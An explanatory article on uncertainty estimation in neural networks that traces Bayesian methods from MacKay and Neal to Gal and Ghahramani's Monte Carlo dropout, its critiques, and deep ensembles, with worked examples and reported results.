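# Uncertainty estimation at Cambridge and Oxford as a route into machine learning safety

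## Neural networks, Bayesian probability and the Cambridge and Oxford groups

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification means attaching a number to a model's prediction to express how uncertain it is, as a weather forecaster does when giving a 70% chance of rain. Neural networks, the models behind most of today's AI, usually produce no such number, or an unreliable one. From about 2015, researchers at the University of Cambridge, and then at Oxford, developed practical ways to estimate this uncertainty and presented the work as a contribution to AI safety.

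Much of AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Uncertainty estimates can help people catch factual errors. If a program mistakes a healthy scan for a diseased one, a high uncertainty figure beside the diagnosis could prompt the doctor to check the scan again. But a program with the wrong goal might make no factual errors, so it is an open question how far the Cambridge and Oxford methods apply to alignment. Answering it requires some knowledge of what a neural network outputs and of the probability theory behind the methods.

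### What a classifier outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. Yarin Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, the Cambridge doctoral thesis at the centre of this line of work, builds the idea up from linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data. The simplest network takes an input $x$ (for a photograph, the list of its pixel values), multiplies it by a table of weights $W_1$, adds a constant $b$, and passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Another table of weights, $W_2$, turns these into the output:

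$$\hat{y} = \sigma(xW_1 + b)W_2$$

Deep learning stacks many such layers. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors on examples with known answers.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. It produces one raw score per label, and a last step, the softmax function, converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_d = \frac{\exp(\hat{y}_d)}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\hat{y}_{d'})}$$

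People often read softmax output as a model's confidence, which Gal calls erroneous. For example, a classifier for three dog breeds might give a photograph raw scores of 6 for beagle, 1 for poodle and 0 for terrier. The softmax turns these into 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The 0.991 would mean a 99% chance that the dog is a beagle only if the classifier were right on about 99 of every 100 photographs that get such a score, and the softmax formula does not guarantee this. Doubling the raw scores to 12, 2 and 0 keeps the breeds in the same order but raises the top score to 0.99995. Training tends to enlarge raw scores in this way because the usual error measure is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct label, so a network that already labels all its training photographs correctly can still reduce the error by enlarging them.

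Reading a network's scores as confidence fails more badly on inputs unlike the training examples. Gal gives the example of a website that identifies a dog's breed from a picture. If somebody uploads a cat, the network has an output for each breed but none for "not a dog", and the scores must add up to 1, so it could give Pomeranian a score of 0.99. Gal would like the site to add that the photograph lies outside the range of its training data, even if it still names a breed. He applies the same point to MRI scans containing structures new to a diagnostic system, and to road scenes missing from a self-driving car's training.

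The score can be high even when the network has had no evidence about cats, because training constrains the function only where there are examples. Elsewhere the function extrapolates. Gal illustrates this with a two-label problem in which the raw score becomes large far from the data and the softmax converts it into a probability of 1. Many other functions fit the same examples about as well but give different values far from them. Passing this whole range of functions through the softmax, rather than just one, gives a much less extreme result far from the data.

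Gal also gives an example in which the model fits a curve instead of assigning labels, using the concentration of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For a point far beyond the measurements, a standard network predicts an unreasonable value with no indication of uncertainty. A probabilistic model also predicts an unreasonable value, but with a wide error band around it. The band marks the prediction as a guess without making it more accurate, so it helps only if a person or another program responds sensibly to it.

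Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is too blurred to tell two similar breeds apart. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from not knowing which model is right. More data of the right kind can reduce it, so the website would have less trouble with cats if its developers added cats to the training set. Many writers therefore call epistemic uncertainty reducible and aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. Gal avoids these terms because a better measuring instrument can also reduce noise.

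### Averaging over many networks

Talk of a "spread of functions" needs a precise meaning, and Bayesian probability supplies one. On the Bayesian view a probability measures how plausible something is given the evidence, and Bayes' theorem prescribes how new evidence changes it. For a neural network the unknown is the setting of all the weights, written $\omega$. The prior, $p(\omega)$, is a probability distribution over settings that the researcher chooses before looking at any data, commonly a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, $p(D|\omega)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\omega$ assigns to the labels in the training data $D$; in a classifier it comes straight from the softmax scores. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

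$$p(\omega|D) = \frac{p(D|\omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(D)}$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is then an average over the posterior:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,\omega)\,p(\omega|D)\,d\omega$$

In words: run $x$ through every possible network, and average the outputs, with each network counting in proportion to its posterior probability.

As a toy example, suppose only two settings of the weights were possible, A and B, equally plausible beforehand. Network A gives the training labels a probability of 0.2, and network B gives them 0.1. The denominator $p(D)$ is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the posterior probability is two thirds for A and one third for B. For a new photograph, A gives a probability of 0.99 that it shows a beagle, and B gives 0.30. Ordinary training keeps only the network that fits best, A, so the prediction is 0.99. The Bayesian average is 2/3 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.76.

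On a clear picture of a beagle, much like the training pictures, A and B would agree and the average would stay high. The training data doesn't determine how they classify a cat, so they may differ, which lowers the average, or they may agree. If every plausible network happens to classify cats as Pomeranians, the average is as confident as any one of them. The posterior covers uncertainty about the weights, given a chosen network design and prior, and both of those choices may be poor. Gal lists uncertainty about the design separately, as structure uncertainty, and groups it with uncertainty about the weights under model uncertainty.

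For a network of any size, nobody can compute the average exactly. Each weight can take a continuum of values, so the little sum that gave 0.15 becomes an integral over all the weights at once:

$$p(D) = \int p(D|\omega)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

With linear regression and a suitable prior, calculus gives the answer. In a neural network, the non-linear functions between the layers rule out such a formula. Brute force is hopeless too, because trying only ten values for each weight of a network with 100 weights means $10^{100}$ combinations, each requiring a pass over the whole training set. Real networks are vastly larger. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts Bayesian networks, still largely confined to small problems, with modern architectures that routinely reach billions of parameters. *Position* (2026), which argues for a return to sampling methods, also identifies $p(D)$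 and the number of weights as the obstacle.

Sampling methods avoid computing $p(D)$ by drawing networks from the posterior and averaging their predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights by simulating the motion of a physical particle, is guaranteed to draw from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. According to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), a single sample for a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and the paper's experiments spread the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The method is therefore useful for finding out what the exact answer looks like, but impractical for a system such as a car.

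Practitioners approximate the posterior because the integral needed to compute it exactly is intractable. Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and adjusts one to be as close as possible to the posterior, with the kind of step-by-step optimisation already used in deep learning. Laplace's method trains one network and fits a bell curve around its weights. A deep ensemble is several separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty; *Position* describes it as a strong baseline that is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. With any of these methods, a misleading uncertainty estimate may come from the approximation or from the underlying model and prior, and it is often hard to tell which.

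### MacKay, Neal and the 1990s

Most of this theory is decades old. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a prior over network weights in 1987. Gal, who traced the history for his thesis, names a 1989 paper by Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla as the earliest he could find on what are now called Bayesian neural networks. Two doctoral students then did the work that later researchers built on.

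David MacKay, a Cambridge graduate, worked at the California Institute of Technology from 1988 to 1991. There he adopted Laplace's method, which John Denker and Yann LeCun at Bell Labs had just applied to neural networks, and tested it extensively. In his thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (MacKay, 1992), defended in December 1991, he derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992), he argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior. He also proposed an approximation that needed little computation and "moderates" the scores of the single most probable network, which improved performance. MacKay had thus diagnosed the problem with the 0.99 and proposed a remedy more than twenty years before the Cambridge work on deep learning.

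In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) found that the quantity $p(D)$, which he called the evidence, correlates with good performance on new data when the model suits the problem, but may not when the model suits it badly. Gal cites an example from MacKay's experiments in which tying together the priors of different layers made the evidence a poor guide.

The other student was Radford Neal in Toronto. His 1994 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (then "hybrid" Monte Carlo) to sample from the posterior. He described this as "computationally very demanding", but he got good results on small data sets. He objected to the single bell curve in MacKay's method, which he thought could work only for problems with few dimensions. He also tried to repeat MacKay's experiments, and he confirmed some but could not reproduce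 others. Gal suggests this was probably because of the error in Laplace's approximation. The blurb for Neal (1996), the book version of the thesis, already mentions open questions about how neural networks "can safely be used when training data is limited". The danger there was overfitting, in which a network fits its own examples closely and does badly on new ones.

Neal also showed in his thesis that a neural network with a bell-curve prior on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of units grows without limit, a result that later mattered a great deal in Cambridge. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given some measurements, it returns a predicted value and a spread for every new point. The spread, which an ordinary neural network does not provide, widens away from the data, and for regression the algebra is exact. The computation grows with the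 cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data requires a thousand times the work.

### Cambridge and Oxford

MacKay returned to Cambridge in 1992 and, by his own account, worked at the Cavendish Laboratory, the university's physics department, until 2013. He started and led the Inference Group there, according to the engineering department's obituary, *Professor Sir David MacKay 1967–2016*. Neil Lawrence, who began a PhD in the university's Computer Laboratory in January 1998, recalls in *David MacKay Symposium* (2016) that Cambridge then had very little machine learning outside that group and Microsoft Research. Lawrence once gave the group a talk on a method for finding the right number of units in a network's hidden layer. Halfway through, MacKay told him that this was the wrong aim and that the layer should have infinitely many units. Lawrence objected that MacKay had himself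 called finding the number one of the main challenges of the field, but MacKay said he no longer thought so. Lawrence counts the exchange among the major reasons he took up Gaussian processes.

The people who later built up machine learning in Cambridge's engineering department had earlier worked at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. The unit opened in July 1998 with £10 million over ten years from a charity of the politician David Sainsbury. Times Higher Education reported at the time that Geoffrey Hinton, already a leading figure in neural networks, would head it. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had been a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto, was among the first faculty and stayed until 2005, according to his University of Cambridge biography. Carl Rasmussen, who had written his PhD under Hinton in Toronto, held a research fellowship at the unit and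 then led a group at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, according to his profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

Ghahramani moved on to Cambridge, where he was teaching a new machine learning course in the autumn of 2006, according to his University of Cambridge news page. Rasmussen joined him as a lecturer in March 2007. By then Rasmussen and Williams had published *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), the standard textbook on the subject and the first unified treatment that a student could work through. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group grew to about 30 researchers and considered Bayesian methods its particular strength. Ghahramani also became deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-led centre that studies the effects of AI on society. Roberto Cipolla ran a computer vision group in the same engineering department,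 and his doctoral student Alex Kendall later worked with Gal on uncertainty in image recognition.

Gal wrote his thesis in this setting, with Ghahramani as supervisor, and finished it in September 2016. In the post announcing it, Gal named MacKay, and MacKay's thesis in particular, as the greatest influence on the writing. Gal accepted the theory of Bayesian neural networks but complained that it had never caught on in deep learning, perhaps because the methods were so impractical. They often required many more parameters and scaled badly. He thought a usable method had to handle large data sets and complex models, work without changes to existing network designs, and be easy to explain to people outside the field. His own proposal reuses dropout, a routine training technique that switches off random units of a network.

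Oxford already had a Bayesian group in its engineering department, where Stephen Roberts and Michael Osborne worked on Gaussian processes and related methods. Gal joined the Department of Computer Science soon after his thesis and founded the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group. He heads the group, according to the University of Oxford's page *Yarin Gal*. It works on theory and on applications in medicine, astronomy and autonomous driving.

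Two institutes in the same cities worked on long-term risks from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Both were concerned with catastrophes that systems far more capable than an image classifier might cause, and alignment was a large part of that concern.

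## Dropout as a measure of model uncertainty

Gal wanted to obtain the Bayesian average from dropout. Whether he succeeded depends on what the resulting number should measure, since a prediction can have both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The formula that separates the two is older than the work on dropout.

### Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

When someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, their doubt about the bias is epistemic. The unpredictability of a single toss, which would remain even if they knew the bias, is aleatoric. After a thousand heads and a thousand tails, beliefs about the bias concentrate around 0.5, but the next toss is as unpredictable as ever. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) use a coin like this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to warn designers of learning agents against confusing the two kinds of uncertainty.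 An agent that explores in order to learn should go where its estimates are uncertain, and noisy outcomes are a poor guide to where that is.

For a classifier the usual yardstick is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A classifier with two labels has zero entropy when it gives one of them a probability of 1, and its maximum, $\log 2$ or about 0.69 nats, at 50/50. The total splits into two parts:

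$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,p(y|x,\omega)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H\big[p(y|x,\omega)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\omega|x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ means averaging over the posterior. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much learning the input's true label would narrow down the weights on average.

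When a two-label classifier's averaged prediction is 0.5, its total uncertainty is 0.69 nats. If every network drawn from the posterior gives 0.5, each has an entropy of 0.69, so their average is also 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If half of the networks give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, they are individually confident but contradict each other. Each has an entropy of only about 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. The two cases can't be told apart from the averaged prediction alone. The beagle from the previous section, with its probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 averaging 0.76, falls in between, with 0.24 of its 0.55 nats aleatoric and 0.31 epistemic.

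The epistemic term entered the Cambridge group's work through active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the example whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior. Calculating this directly requires the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters and a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate, which means 2,000 posteriors for 1,000 candidates with two possible labels. But the quantity is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so they could compute it from the outputs with a single posterior. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). A program that chose by total entropy could instead repeatedly request labels in noisy regions, where another label adds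 little information.

Ghahramani co-wrote the paper, which used Gaussian processes, so the group already had the right formula when Gal began looking for a way to sample many plausible networks with little computation.

### Dropout training as approximate inference

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 as a defence against overfitting. Each time a training example passes through the network, the program draws a random 0 or 1 for every unit and multiplies the unit's value by it. A unit that draws 0 contributes nothing to that pass. With one mask $z_1$ for the inputs and another, $z_2$, for the hidden units, the simple network of the previous section becomes

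$$\hat{y} = \sigma(x(z_1W_1)+b)(z_2W_2)$$

During training, dropout uses new masks for each example. After training, the standard practice is to switch every unit back on and multiply the weights by $p$, the probability of keeping a unit. The network then always gives the same output for the same input.

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which they had circulated as a preprint the year before, argued that this routine already performs variational inference. As their family of simple distributions, $q(\omega)$, they took networks with randomly deleted units:

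$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

$M_i$ is a fixed table of weights for layer $i$, and each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Drawing a network from $q$ means drawing masks, so the only parameters to learn are the weights $M_i$, which ordinary dropout training already learns. A layer of 1,024 units has $2^{1024}$ possible masks, and the networks they produce all share the same weights.

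The usual measure of the distance between $q$ and the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It expands to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\omega|D)) = \log p(D) - \int q(\omega)\log p(D|\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\omega))$$

The evidence $p(D)$ is intractable, but it does not depend on $q$, so minimising the other two terms also minimises the divergence. The integral rewards a good fit to the training data, and the last term penalises distance from the prior.

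Both terms correspond to something that a developer using dropout already computes. The integral is an average over all possible masks, which Gal and Ghahramani estimate with one random mask per training example. For the last term they derive an approximation proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Developers call that penalty weight decay and use it routinely to keep weights small. After rescaling, the loss is

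$$\mathcal{L} \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{-\log p(y_n|x_n,\hat{\omega}_n)}{\tau} + \sum_i\left(\frac{p_i l^2}{2\tau N}\|M_i\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2\tau N}\|m_i\|^2\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\hat{\omega}_n$ is the masked set of weights for example $n$, and $m_i$ holds the constants that layer $i$ adds. The precision $\tau$ is one divided by the variance of the noise in the data, and $l$ sets how tightly the prior holds the weights to zero. If errors count by their square, this is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay $\lambda$, provided that

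$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Under this interpretation, training a network with dropout and weight decay implicitly sets a noise level and a prior.

The derivation uses a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes that Andreas Damianou and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2013. A Gaussian process needs a covariance function, which sets how closely the values at two inputs vary together. In the appendix, Gal and Ghahramani write this function as an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then replace it with an average over $K$ units, where $K$ is the width of the network. This adapts Neal's result about infinitely wide networks to finite ones. In a companion paper on image networks, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), they work directly with distributions over the weights.

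To obtain the uncertainty, the user leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network $T$ times with fresh masks. This is Monte Carlo dropout. The mean and variance of the prediction are approximately

$$\mathbb{E}(y)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\tau^{-1}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2-\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\Big)^2$$

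If five passes give 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, the mean is 2.0 and the variance between the passes is 0.068. With a noise variance $\tau^{-1}$ of 0.05, the total variance is 0.118, a standard deviation of about 0.34. The 0.068 represents epistemic uncertainty and the 0.05 represents aleatoric uncertainty. For a classifier, the user averages the softmax scores and applies the entropy formula to the passes. Researchers had averaged such passes before to improve accuracy, but interpreting their spread as uncertainty was new.

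The method works on existing networks trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth figures but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. They noted that the passes can run in parallel, which would take no longer than a single pass.

### The first experiments

The carbon dioxide example from Gal's thesis comes from this paper. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the data set held only about 200 measurements. The error band kept widening with distance from the data when the networks used ReLU, the non-linearity that turns negative numbers into zero, but stopped growing when they used the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off. Gal and Ghahramani explained that each non-linearity corresponds to a different Gaussian process. Still, a developer who picks the hyperbolic tangent also caps the uncertainty far from the data, perhaps without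 realising it.

For classification they used LeNet, an early image network, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits with dropout only before the last layer. They rotated an image of a 1 to make 12 images and ran each through the network 100 times. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. Around the middle of the sequence, the softmax score for a label could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which units dropout removed. They suggest that a system this uncertain should ask a person for the label.

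The numerical comparison tested dropout on ten regression data sets against an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, a technique designed for Bayesian neural networks. The results below give the root-mean-square error, for which lower is better, and the log-likelihood, for which higher is better. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the true value, so it penalizes both confident errors and needlessly wide error bands.

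| Data set (examples) | Error: variational / prob. backprop. / dropout | Log-likelihood: variational / prob. backprop. / dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics (308) | 6.89 / 1.02 / 1.11 | −3.43 / −1.63 / −1.55 |
| Boston housing (506) | 4.32 / 3.01 / 2.97 | −2.90 / −2.57 / −2.46 |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 7.19 / 5.67 / 5.23 | −3.39 / −3.16 / −3.04 |
| Protein structure (45,730) | 4.84 / 4.73 / 4.36 | −2.99 / −2.97 / −2.89 |
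| Song release year (515,345) | 9.034 / 8.879 / 8.849 | −3.622 / −3.603 / −3.588 |

Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets, and the authors claim it had significantly lower error on all but the yacht data. That overstates the result for Boston housing, where the gap of 0.04 is much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.19.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the spread between passes. These networks had 50 hidden units and dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, almost four passes in five switch off no units, so the passes can hardly have differed. Most of the stated uncertainty at that rate probably came from the constant noise term $\tau^{-1}$, tuned on held-out data. Dropout did make some difference. On Boston housing, the same network with a rate of zero had an error of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59, about the same as probabilistic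 backpropagation.

The last experiment was in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A simulated agent with nine "eyes" moved around a flat world containing red circles, which brought a reward, and green ones, which brought a penalty. The standard agent usually took the action with the best estimated value and otherwise acted at random. The dropout agent ran one random pass before every move and took the action that looked best in that pass, a version of Thompson sampling. This leads it to try different actions when the passes disagree and to use what it has learned when they agree. The dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard agent needed 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because, Gal and Ghahramani explain, it was still sampling random moves.

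### Which uncertainty helps in computer vision

In Gal and Ghahramani's formula the noise $\tau^{-1}$ is the same for every input. That makes little sense for images, where a distant or reflective object is much harder to measure than a nearby matt one. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave the network a second output, the variance $\sigma^2$ of the noise at each pixel, and combined it with Monte Carlo dropout. With $T$ passes, each giving a prediction $\hat{y}_t$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$, the total is

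$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\hat{y}_t^2-\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\hat{y}_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\hat{\sigma}_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

No data set comes with correct answers for $\sigma^2$, so the network has to learn it indirectly. The loss for each pixel is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}(y-\hat{y})^2+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

If a distance estimate is off by 2 metres, the loss is 2.0 with $\sigma^2=1$, about 1.2 with $\sigma^2=4$, and 1.5 with $\sigma^2=16$. The loss is lowest at $\sigma^2=4$, the square of the error. Training thus raises the predicted variance wherever the network tends to be wrong, and the logarithm keeps it from rising everywhere. Pixels with a high variance also count for less in training, so mislabelled or unpredictable pixels do less damage.

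Kendall and Gal tested this on two tasks, labelling every pixel in an image and estimating how far away each pixel is. On CamVid, a set of road scenes, the score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The plain network scored 67.1%, rising to 67.4% with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2% with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5% with both. The 0.1-point gain from epistemic uncertainty alone was smaller than the 0.2 points by which their reimplementation of the plain network beat the original. For distance estimation on the Make3D data set, aleatoric uncertainty cut the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, and epistemic uncertainty cut it to 0.162. Using both also gave 0.149, but raised the root-mean-square error from 3.92 to 4.08. Kendall and Gal conclude that modelling aleatoric uncertainty is more useful when there is a lot of data.

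Epistemic uncertainty proved its worth when they changed the amount and kind of data:

| Training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | Indoor rooms | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

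The epistemic variance falls as the training set grows and rises on unfamiliar scenes, while the aleatoric variance barely changes. The separation was less clean in the pixel-labelling task. The aleatoric figure more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, when they took a network trained on road scenes and tested it on indoor rooms, although they conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase in such cases. They also found that either kind, modelled alone, ranked pixels by reliability in nearly the same order, which they take to mean that each partly compensates when the other is not modelled.

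Running time was the main practical problem. The aleatoric output added almost nothing to it, but the epistemic part required 50 passes, and Kendall and Gal's network was too large for the graphics card to run them in parallel. An image that had taken 150 milliseconds could therefore take 7.5 seconds, in which time a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels more than 200 metres. The constant running time that Gal and Ghahramani promised thus depends on having enough memory to run the passes in parallel, or on restricting dropout to the last few layers. Kendall and Gal left a real-time measure of epistemic uncertainty to future research.

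### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

Osband raised the best-known objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. In a network with one weight of 2, an input of 1 and a keep-probability of 0.5, half of the passes return 2 and the other half return 0, so the mean is 1 and the variance is $2^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. This calculation does not include the number of observations. If training leaves the weight at 2, the variance is 1 after both ten observations and ten million, whereas a real posterior would have narrowed almost to a point by ten million.

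Osband and colleagues later put the objection in general form. They prove that training a network with a fixed dropout rate on a data set gives the same distribution over dropout networks as training it on many copies of that data set. An agent that relies on dropout therefore cannot distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones. They admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", and it holds the weight penalty fixed, while in Gal and Ghahramani's loss the penalty weakens as $N$ grows. But a weaker penalty only lets the weights fit the data more closely, and the masks stay just as random.

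The spread can shrink in practice. Kendall and Gal fixed their dropout rate at 0.2, yet the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 when they trained on four times as much data. New and varied examples change the weights, and a network can come to give similar answers under different masks. No theorem guarantees that this happens, or that it happens at the right speed. The spread seems to have stayed too large in the agent that kept making random moves after 1,000 batches.

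Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replied from Cambridge with *Concrete Dropout*, which learns the dropout rate from the data. Users had been finding good rates by trying out many values, which takes too much computation for large models and is impossible in reinforcement learning. Training by small steps needs quantities that change smoothly, but the values in a dropout mask jump between 0 and 1. *Concrete Dropout* therefore replaces the masks with a smooth approximation whose values are mostly close to 0 or 1. The variational loss also contains a term that favours random masks. This term has less influence as the data set grows, so the rate can fall, and the spread with it. They report better uncertainty estimates and less time spent on trial runs. In the acknowledgements, they thank Osband for discussions that led to the work.

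Osband and his colleagues accept that tuning the dropout rate improves the approximation, but note that there are no guarantees about how fast the estimate converges or how close it is to exact inference. They add a problem specific to reinforcement learning, where an agent estimates the value of a situation partly from the value of the one that follows it. Suppose that situation 1 always leads to situation 2, whose value is uncertain. The value of situation 1 must then be equally uncertain, but under the usual squared-error training the best fit for situation 1 is the average value with no uncertainty. This happens whether the uncertainty about situation 2 comes from dropout or from exact Bayesian inference.

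### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose the training inputs lie in two separate clusters. A sensible error band would be narrow at each cluster and wider in the gap. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong and Burt (2019) prove that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, there are simple cases where neither Monte Carlo dropout nor a Gaussian approximation that treats the weights as independent can give substantially more uncertainty between two regions of low uncertainty.

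With dropout on the hidden units the reason is short. The masks are independent, so the variance of the output is

$$p(1-p)\sum_k w_k^2\,\sigma_k(x)^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight that connects unit $k$ to the output and $\sigma_k(x)$ is the unit's value. A ReLU unit is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its square is flat and then curves upwards. A sum of such curves can sag between two points but cannot bulge. If the variance is low at both clusters, it is low everywhere on the line between them.

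As far as the experiments could show, exact inference does not have this defect, so the approximation must be the cause. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the error band to find gaps in the training data. A system trained only on data from noon and midnight might show no extra uncertainty at dusk.

Foong and Burt prove that this limit does not apply to deeper networks, where both kinds of approximation can in principle represent flexible uncertainty. In *Liberty or Depth* (2020), written at Oxford, Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal also defend simple approximations in deep networks. When a network multiplies several layers of independent weights together, the products are no longer independent, so a deep network can get from simple distributions what a shallow one could get only from complicated ones. They made this case for Gaussian distributions over the weights, and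 dropout was not their main subject. The remaining disagreement is about training. Foong and Burt found that similar gaps can persist in deeper networks after ordinary variational training, even though better solutions exist, so the user still has to check whether the trained network has found a good one.

### Whether the method is Bayesian

Ghahramani himself co-wrote *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), which shows that the quantity dropout supposedly minimises is not well defined. The dropout distribution gives a sizeable probability to weights of exactly zero, but the true posterior, like the bell curve from which it starts, spreads its probability smoothly and gives none to any exact value. The KL divergence between the two is therefore infinite for every setting of the weights, so no setting comes closer than another. Gal and Ghahramani's appendix avoids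 this by using very narrow bell curves in place of exact values, but the divergence grows without limit as the curves narrow. Hron and colleagues repaired the argument with a modified divergence that stays finite.

Loïc Le Folgoc and colleagues went further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), written with medical imaging in mind. They argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the posterior of the original one. On test problems with a known exact answer, the dropout distribution gave zero probability to the true model. They also object to the distribution's several separate peaks. Gal and Ghahramani had expected such peaks and suggested that the mean and variance give only a glimpse of a rich distribution. Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that the peaks come from the dropout masks and don't reflect the data. In Osband's single-weight example, for instance, the predictions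 cluster at 0 and 2, with none near the mean of 1, whatever the data.

Even if the spread between passes is not Bayesian, it may still be useful. But the main attraction of the original paper was the theory behind its uncertainty estimates. Without that theory, the spread is one heuristic among several and has to be judged against the others by its results.

### Deep ensembles

The strongest competitor to dropout was deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell of DeepMind proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017). They train about five copies of a network on the whole data set, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. Each copy also estimates the noise in the data, as Kendall and Gal's networks do. They average the copies' predictions and use the disagreement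 between the copies as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

On the regression data sets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, ensembles matched or beat dropout on log-likelihood in most cases, though their prediction errors were often somewhat larger. Ensembles probably do well because separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, while dropout networks all share the same weights. An ensemble of five requires training and storing five networks, but it needs only five passes at prediction time, compared with 50 for dropout.

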